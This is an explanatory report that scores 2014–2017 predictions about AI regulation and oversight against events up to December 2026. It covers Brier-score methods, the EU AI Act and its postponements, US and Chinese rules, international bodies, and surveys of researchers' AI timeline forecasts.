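# How well predictions about AI oversight from 2014 to 2017 held up

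## What was predicted, and how a prediction about oversight can be scored

Many people made public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) between 2014 and 2017, including AI researchers, lawyers, government officials, campaigners and the heads of technology companies. They predicted how governments would regulate AI, which international bodies would watch over it, how fast the technology would advance and which of its dangers would matter. Much of this concerned AI oversight, meaning the laws, agencies, standards, international bodies and outside checks that constrain how people build or use AI. After about a decade, we can compare many of the predictions with events and ask which forecasters and which ways of reasoning did best.

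### AI and its regulation in 2016

AI systems of the time did one job each. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by seventeen experts as the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, reported no known "general purpose" AI and said that each application took years of specialised research. Progress within those narrow jobs had surprised even specialists. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the National Science and Technology Council, noted that the best error rate on a popular image-recognition test fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

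Hardly any law dealt with AI by name. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, counts no AI-related laws in the G20 countries in 2016 and one AI-related regulation issued by US federal agencies that year. The previous year's edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), covered 114 countries and counted one law for 2016. But in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulated AI in medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration in drones and the Securities and Exchange Commission in automated trading. A search for laws that contain the words "artificial intelligence" will miss much of this regulation.

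Public debate about AI grew as the technology came into wider use. Lenders already used machine learning to predict credit risk, and American states used algorithms when considering parole. The first death in a self-driving car, a Tesla, happened in 2016. In July 2015 more than 1,000 researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from a research centre on existential risk, listed Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among the signatories. The White House held five public workshops on AI in 2016, which drew over 2,000 people. It also received 161 written comments in response to a public request, most of them against broad regulation of AI at that stage.

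### Forecasts, proposals and warnings

A forecast is a statement about the future that later events can show to be right or wrong. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel made one about US law when it said that, given how administrative law worked there, it seemed "unlikely that AI will be treated comprehensively in the near term." The wording is loose, but if Congress had passed a general AI statute in 2018, most people would have agreed that the panel was wrong.

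A proposal is a statement about what should happen. The same panel held that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be "misguided", because AI had no clear definition and the risks differed so much between fields. A parliament that passes a general AI law a year later doesn't prove this advice wrong. A proposal can therefore be scored only on any predictions it contains. In hindsight, people can easily mistake an argument for creating an AI agency for a prediction that one would be created.

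A conditional forecast, "if X, then Y", can be scored only if X happened. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) said that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Scoring that forecast first requires deciding whether a major power did push ahead, and by how much. The letter also contains an unconditional forecast (deploying such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades"), a proposal for a ban, and a warning that the weapons would eventually reach terrorists through the black market.

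The warning is hard to score because a person who warns usually means that some harm will follow unless somebody acts. If governments act and the harm doesn't happen, the warning may have been right and prompted them to prevent it, or the danger may never have existed. The signatories pointed to earlier treaties against chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons. Suppose someone had warned, before the laser treaty, that armies would soon blind soldiers by the thousand. That didn't happen, but we can't know whether it would have happened without the treaty.

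A warning can be scored as an ordinary forecast only if nobody acts on it. It then succeeds if the harm arrives and fails if the stated time runs out first. Most cases fall in between, because governments usually do something, though seldom what the warner asked for. Warnings against alarm have the same problem. The One Hundred Year Study panel predicted that a fearful society would make missteps that slowed AI or drove it underground. That prediction can't be scored if the public stayed calm.

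### The Brier score

Forecasts that come with probabilities allow a proper measurement. The usual one goes back to a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For events that either happen or do not, its common modern form is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Random guesses average 0.33, a benchmark that Levermore (2023) used when scoring a 2016 survey of AI researchers. (Brier's original version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice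 as large.)

Here is an invented example. In 2016 an imaginary forecaster makes three predictions about an imaginary country for the end of 2020.

| Invented forecast | Probability given | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes a law on self-driving cars | 0.8 | Happened (1) | 0.04 |
| The government creates an AI agency | 0.3 | Did not happen (0) | 0.09 |
| The country bans autonomous weapons | 0.6 | Did not happen (0) | 0.36 |

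The squared gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the weapons ban, where the forecaster thought the wrong outcome was more likely.

Squaring the gaps has a useful consequence: honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The score to expect is then

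$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and the second does not depend on what the forecaster says. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with false confidence "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely but states 100 per cent adds 0.09 to their expected score.

Hardly anybody who made predictions about AI oversight gave a number. They used words like "unlikely" or "virtually inevitable". One could convert these words into probabilities, but the score would depend on the numbers chosen. If "very unlikely" means 5 per cent and the event happens, the penalty is 0.90; if it means 15 per cent, the penalty is 0.72. Most oversight forecasts are only precise enough to be judged in words.

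### The simple rules a forecaster must beat

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. In Brier's example, a forecaster made ten rain forecasts and it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. Someone with no skill who said "30 per cent" every time would have scored 0.42, and the difference between the two scores is the evidence of skill. The 30 per cent is a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before.

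Oversight has no climate records to compare predictions against, but simple rules can serve as a baseline. One is the no-change forecast, which predicts that things will stay as they are. In the invented example, a rule that gave every new measure a 10 per cent chance would have scored about 0.28, which is worse than the forecaster's score. If the law on self-driving cars had also failed, the rule would have scored 0.01 and the forecaster 0.36. Changing the outcome of one event out of three reverses the result, which is a reason to distrust rankings based on a handful of predictions.

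The other rule, trend extrapolation, predicts that a measured trend will continue. It requires choices, such as whether to treat a decline as linear or proportional. The image-recognition error fell by about 5.6 percentage points a year between 2011 and 2015. Extending that linear decline gives an error below zero for 2016, while extending the proportional decline of about 39 per cent a year gives an error near 2 per cent.

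In 2016 there was almost no AI law to extrapolate from, so both rules implied that almost none would follow. Over the next nine years, both proved badly wrong. Stanford HAI counted 58 AI-related regulations issued by US federal agencies in 2025. A 2016 prediction that more regulation was coming was more accurate than either rule, but it earns little credit because it was so broad.

The no-change rule is much harder to beat over short periods. According to Stanford HAI, federal regulations rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, and state laws from 49 to 131. Extending those trends in a straight line gives 93 regulations and 213 state laws for 2025. The actual numbers were 58 and 150, both closer to the 2024 figures than to the straight-line forecasts. These counts can test a forecast about the quantity of regulation but not one about its force, because one major law can matter more than dozens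 of narrow ones.

### Five verdicts and the rules for inclusion

A prediction qualifies for scoring if its maker stated it publicly between 2014 and 2017 and it concerned regulation, international bodies, the timeline of the technology or the framing of risk (which dangers people would take seriously). Later recollections of what someone thought at the time do not qualify. A prediction's date is the day it first appeared in public. The Future of Life Institute website dates the weapons letter 9 February 2016, but the organisers announced the letter on 28 July 2015, so it counts as a 2015 prediction.

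Each qualifying prediction receives one of five verdicts, on the record up to December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Came true | The event happened as described, within the stated time |
| Partly came true | It happened late or in a weaker form, or only some parts of a compound forecast happened |
| Did not come true | The time ran out, or events settled the matter the other way |
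| Not yet due | The deadline lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter |
| Too vague to score | Fair-minded readers could look at the same events and disagree about whether it happened |

The National Science and Technology Council wrote in October 2016 that broad machine intelligence at the human level was "very unlikely" within twenty years. This forecast could fail at any time before October 2036, but it cannot come true until then. A 2026 tally of settled forecasts can therefore include long-range sceptical forecasts that failed, but none that succeeded.

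Many confidently worded predictions are too vague to score. The One Hundred Year Study panel called pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation inevitable, but it gave no date or measure of pressure, and some group always wants tougher regulation. The panel also expected self-driving transport to be commonplace "soon". A resident of a city with robotaxis could judge that prediction correct, while a resident of a city without them could judge it wrong.

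Resolving a forecast means deciding by stated criteria whether it came true, and this can go wrong even when the forecast is exact. An invented example is "The United States will have passed at least 26 AI-related laws by the end of 2025." Stanford HAI had counted 27 by the end of 2024, but a year later, using a new method, it counted 25 through 2025. The forecast is true by the first count and false by the second. Forecasts about what AI can do have the same problem, and Levermore called his own rulings on them "somewhat subjective". Published scores exist for some of these capability forecasts but for very few forecasts about oversight. Unless a verdict is attributed to a named researcher, it is a new judgement based on the public record and is open to dispute.

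### Where the scoring can mislead

People repeat memorable predictions more often than ordinary ones. For the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked many early AI predictions against their original sources and found that several famous blunders looked different in the originals. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but on the same page he expected people to keep the advantage in several kinds of job. Collections of forecasts can also be unrepresentative. About 70 per cent of one set that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists and the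 interviewees of a single writer. The best protection is to include every forecast in a document, even the dull ones, and to read each in context.

Hindsight biases how people read old forecasts. A reader who knows how things turned out will find the sentence in a long report that fits the outcome, and will interpret "soon" or "pressure" in whichever sense makes the writer look wise or foolish. Muehlhauser asked himself whether, in the 1960s, he would have believed the critics of AI optimism. He guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would have persuaded him, but admitted he could not be confident. Deciding what a forecast meant before looking up the outcome helps, but anyone doing this in 2026 already knows most of the outcomes.

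The last difficulty is that the decade happened only once, and no method of reading the predictions can change that. Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress went from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and the number of federal AI regulations also rose most steeply after 2022. Stanford HAI links the jump in witnesses to the arrival of generative AI tools in late 2022. Forecasters would have been right or wrong about many things together, depending on whether they expected something like those tools. A statistical rule of thumb is that *n* forecasts whose errors have an average correlation *r* carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* were 0.3, fifty forecasts would carry about as much information as three independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation for AI oversight, but it is surely well above zero, so a difference between two groups of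 forecasters has to be large before it means much.

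## What happened: AI oversight from 2018 to December 2026

At the start of 2018, no country had a general law on AI. By December 2026, the European Union and South Korea each had one in force, and China had several narrower binding rules. The United States had a few state laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) but no comprehensive federal statute. Governments had also founded many international bodies to discuss AI, but almost none of them could impose binding rules.

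The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its most demanding duties do not apply until December 2027, and nobody may be enforcing a duty even after it applies. A forecast such as "Europe will regulate AI by 2025" could therefore be true or false depending on whether the reader uses the date the law entered into force, the date its duties apply, or the date enforcement begins.

### The European Union's AI Act

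The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from 25 May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have serious consequences for a person, such as the refusal of a loan. National data protection authorities enforce it with fines.

The European Commission proposed a separate law for AI on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated by its research service in October 2026, describes a proposal based on levels of risk, with no rules specific to general-purpose models. The member states and the Parliament added a chapter on those models, which include OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. OpenAI released ChatGPT during their negotiations, which led to a deal in December 2023. The Act was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 1 August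 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since then.

The Act bans the practices at the top of its scale outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring borrowers and controlling safety components in transport or surgery. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, keep logs and make sure that a person can oversee it. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act sets no rules for most other systems.

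General-purpose models have their own rules because they have no single use to place on the Act's risk scale. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a class the Act defines partly by the computation used in training, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers until a year later.

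The high-risk duties are worded generally, so engineers need technical standards to know what counts as complying. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament timeline, the bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by then. It pointed companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the Code doesn't give a company the main legal benefit of following a standard, which is being presumed to comply with the law.

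### The Digital Omnibus

The missing standards were one of the reasons the EU gave for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 as part of a package of changes to digital law. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*, a record of the steps in between, dates the entry into force to 27 July 2026. That was six days before the duties for most high-risk systems would have begun. (The Parliament's researchers give 29 May as the date of adoption, whereas A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, dates the regulation 8 July. None of the deadlines depends on which is right.)

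| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
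| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* stressed the extra time for high-risk systems and the lighter requirements for certain kinds of business. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading the law as a broad pause in European regulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) said that the Act had demanded too much of high-risk systems from the start. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had mainly bought itself time. The table supports both the warning and Raposo's complaint, since the bans and the model duties kept their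 dates while the high-risk duties moved by 12 to 16 months.

The same law also made it illegal, from 2 December 2026, to sell or use AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, but one day is too short to judge enforcement.

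Enforcement of the Act as a whole is nearly as new. It began on 2 August 2026 for most of the rules then in force, so by December there were four months of experience. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and some systems built on them, while national authorities handle much of the rest. The Omnibus changed this division of responsibility, and the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS describes exceptions in which national authorities, rather than the Office, supervise.

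### The United States: orders from the White House

Presidents set federal AI policy in these years mostly through executive orders, which bind government agencies without a vote in Congress and which the next president can cancel. The main federal AI statute of the early years, the National AI Initiative Act, coordinated research and placed no limits on companies. It passed in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress enacted over President Trump's veto.

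In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration about testing and security. On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. The order also used a 1950 law on defence production to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make these reports regular but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. For most of the next year and a half, federal policy aimed to remove obstacles to AI development.

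Security concerns led the federal government to resume some oversight in 2026. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up federal agency reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary.

Ten days later, on 12 June 2026, the US government issued a binding export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The government had used export controls since October 2022 to keep advanced chips from China, and it now applied them to named AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the directive in its account of a survey of forecasters that had closed shortly before. One question asked when a major government would restrict the initial public release of an AI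 system on safety grounds. The institute ruled that the directive didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. That ruling fits the question's wording, but a looser question about governments restricting powerful AI would probably have resolved the other way.

### The United States: the states and Congress

The binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's governor vetoed a first bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, but the state cannot block a release. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2027,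 and Illinois also had a frontier safety law by June 2026.

The AI industry's supporters in Washington have tried several times to override state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stayed in place.

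In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call reported that the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years but left alone state laws on how people use AI. In exchange, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for handling "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day. California's law has similar thresholds, so the draft would have made a state model national law while stopping states from going further. Safety groups objected to that limit on states. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a ceiling.

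In June 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, said he was working on "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan AI legislation (Jalonick 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*). Eleven months later his group of two Democrats and two Republicans produced a report, but no comprehensive bill followed. The report's main recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to Jalonick (2024).

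Congress did pass narrower laws. In its February 2026 tracker of selected federal AI bills, the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 19 May 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Stanford HAI's count of 25 AI-related federal laws through 2025 is higher because it covers a much wider range of measures, including laws that fund research or give agencies tasks.

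By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Proposals differed greatly in ambition and included Senator John Kennedy's plan for a kill switch, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). None had a date for a vote. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing the leadership to schedule one for their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

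The most serious talks involved the Republican majority leader, John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes the terms under discussion. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

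Nothing came of it before the elections. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only step Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

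The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that the outgoing Republican Congress had declined to pass restrictions on AI. The planned bills would require independent testing of advanced systems and clarify when companies are liable for harm. The president has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed on 20 November, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) still described federal action as a party demand. With under four weeks left in the year, any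 prediction of a comprehensive federal AI statute by the end of 2026 looks almost certain to fail.

### China's binding rules

China regulated AI sooner than Europe or the United States, one technology at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, wrote most of the rules together with other ministries. The rules bind companies but rank below statutes passed by the national legislature.

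The first set took effect on 1 March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, articles or products a person sees. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and those whose services can sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media such as deepfakes, followed on 10 January 2023. They require providers to label content that could mislead the public and to check users' identities.

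The regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and the final version took effect that August. The regulator softened the draft considerably after public consultation. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, whereas the final text calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts AI that companies develop or use without offering it to the public in China. The final rules kept the political requirements that content reflect "core socialist values" and that any service that could influence public opinion undergo a security assessment. A fourth set of rules, in force since 1 September 2025, requires AI-generated content to carry labels, some visible to people and others hidden in the file's data.

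These rules have force because a company generally needs the regulator's approval before offering a chatbot to the public. The regulator reported that 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024. The system counts as AI oversight, but it serves censorship as well as safety, which few of the Western writers who called for oversight had in mind.

China does not appear to have a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI since January 2026, but only in an article that supports research and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect on 22 January 2026 with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. Japan's general AI law, passed in May 2025, promotes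 AI and contains no penalties.

### International bodies and agreements

Much of the international work on AI oversight consisted of principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed a version of them a month later. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. In October 2023 the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. None of these documents binds the governments or companies it addresses, though binding laws, including the EU's, later used the OECD's definition of an AI system.

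Leaving aside the separate talks on autonomous weapons, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the closest treaty to a general agreement on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Countries outside Europe can join, and the signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and the EU. The convention requires states to ensure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each state can choose between applying the treaty's rules and taking other measures. The convention exempts national security and provides for no fines and no court of its own. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members, and it did not have them at the end of 2025.

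A series of summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce enough. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment, and the American and British governments refused to sign its statement. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The commitments from all four summits were voluntary, and no organization checks whether the signatories keep them.

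The Bletchley summit also led to some lasting institutions. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the summit, and governments agreed to support a scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full version appeared in January 2025. An international network of safety institutes, with ten members, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. These institutes test models, usually by agreement with the companies. Later changes to their names reflected a change in politics. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The staff and the technical work largely stayed the same.

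The United Nations moved more slowly. In September 2024 its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 and scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over American opposition. The panel assesses evidence and makes no rules, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others to exchange views. The panel supports predictions of an international scientific body for AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but nothing comparable supports predictions of an international regulator.

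By November 2026 the debate had moved far but had produced few binding commitments. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. The text set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not.

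On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). No government has to act on his call.

### How long each measure took

The table below counts the years from each measure's first official proposal to the day its duties first bound anyone. For laws, the count starts with the first draft or bill, not with earlier strategy papers. The choice of starting point matters most for California, where the count starts with the vetoed bill of February 2024; starting with the bill that passed would give 1.0 year instead of 1.9. For the federal statute, the count starts with Schumer's announcement of June 2023. Others had introduced AI bills earlier, so this start date makes Congress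 look faster. The table omits voluntary declarations because they never bind anyone.

The executive branches in Beijing and Washington acted within about a year. The EU took about four years to apply its first bans and will take about seven to apply the last high-risk duties. A forecaster in 2016 could have roughly predicted the EU's pace from the General Data Protection Regulation, which the Commission proposed in January 2012. By May 2016 its published start date was May 2018, 6.3 years after the proposal. This is only one case, but it would have been a better guide than assuming that European law takes effect as soon as politicians announce it. Acting quickly also had a drawback in Washington, where the quickest broad measure lasted less than 15 months. Even in the EU, postponing duties took much less time than creating them.

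| Measure | First official proposal | First binding duties | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 0.3 |
| China: recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 0.5 |
| China: synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 1.0 |
| China: labelling | September 2024 | September 2025 | 1.0 |
| US: executive order on AI | No published draft | October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 0 |
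| US: directive on two Anthropic models | No published draft | June 2026 | 0 |
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | 0.9 |
| California: frontier model law | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1.9 |
| New York: frontier model law | March 2025 | Due January 2027 | 1.8 |
| US: comprehensive federal statute | June 2023 | None by early December 2026 | 3.5 so far |
| EU: Digital Omnibus, postponement of duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 0.7 |
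| EU: nudification ban, counted from the Omnibus proposal | November 2025 | December 2026 | 1.0 |
| EU: AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | Due December 2027 | 6.6 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk AI in products | April 2021 | Due August 2028 | 7.3 |
| Council of Europe convention | June 2022 | Not in force at the end of 2025 | More than 3.5 |

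## What surveys of researchers and technology experts predicted

In the summer of 2016, before most of these laws existed, two large groups of experts made predictions about AI. Machine learning researchers gave dates and probabilities for what machines would be able to do. A looser group of technologists, academics and executives described how algorithms would change life by 2026, and many of them discussed whether anyone would be able to oversee those algorithms. The researchers' forecasts can be scored with a Brier score, but much of what the second group wrote is too vague to score.

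### When machines would match people

In an earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) collected answers in 2012 and 2013. (The paper is older than the 2016 survey; 2025 is the year they posted it to an online archive.) They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. Their median respondent saw an even chance of it by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075, and none of those dates has arrived.

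Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed a more clearly defined population and used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied, about one in five. The replies arrived between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so a forecast for "ten years from now" refers to mid-2026. They defined high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". They asked respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

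Each person gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and then averaged the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Here *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the chance that respondent *i* gives to the event happening within *t* years. The survey's headline date is the year in which the average, *F*(*t*), reaches 50 per cent. For high-level machine intelligence, that was 2061, 45 years away. The average reached 10 per cent after nine years, in 2025. That year passed without such a machine, which is consistent with a forecast of 10 per cent.

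| Milestone | Even chance by | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2024 | Came true |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | Came true |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |
| Do every task | 2061 | Not yet due |
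| Do every job | 2138 | Not yet due |

The forecast for truck driving is the next to reach its predicted date. Driverless trucks have carried freight on a few Texas highways since 2025, but they are still some way from doing a truck driver's whole job anywhere.

Forecasts varied widely around the average, depending on where respondents had studied. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The two countries with the most respondents, China and the United States, had medians of 28 and 76 years. Forecasts did not differ by seniority or citation count. Grace and colleagues offered no explanation for the regional gap, and the 30-year forecast runs until 2046.

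The researchers who commented on public expectations of AI also mostly thought they were too high. In the full results of AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 respondents described what people misunderstood about AI. Thirteen said people thought general AI was closer than it was, and two said people thought it was further away.

### How the question changed the answer

Half the researchers received a probability and had to supply a year, while the rest did the reverse. The two groups' forecasts should have been consistent, but they were not. The first group's median forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years. The second group's median forecast for the same period was a 30 per cent chance.

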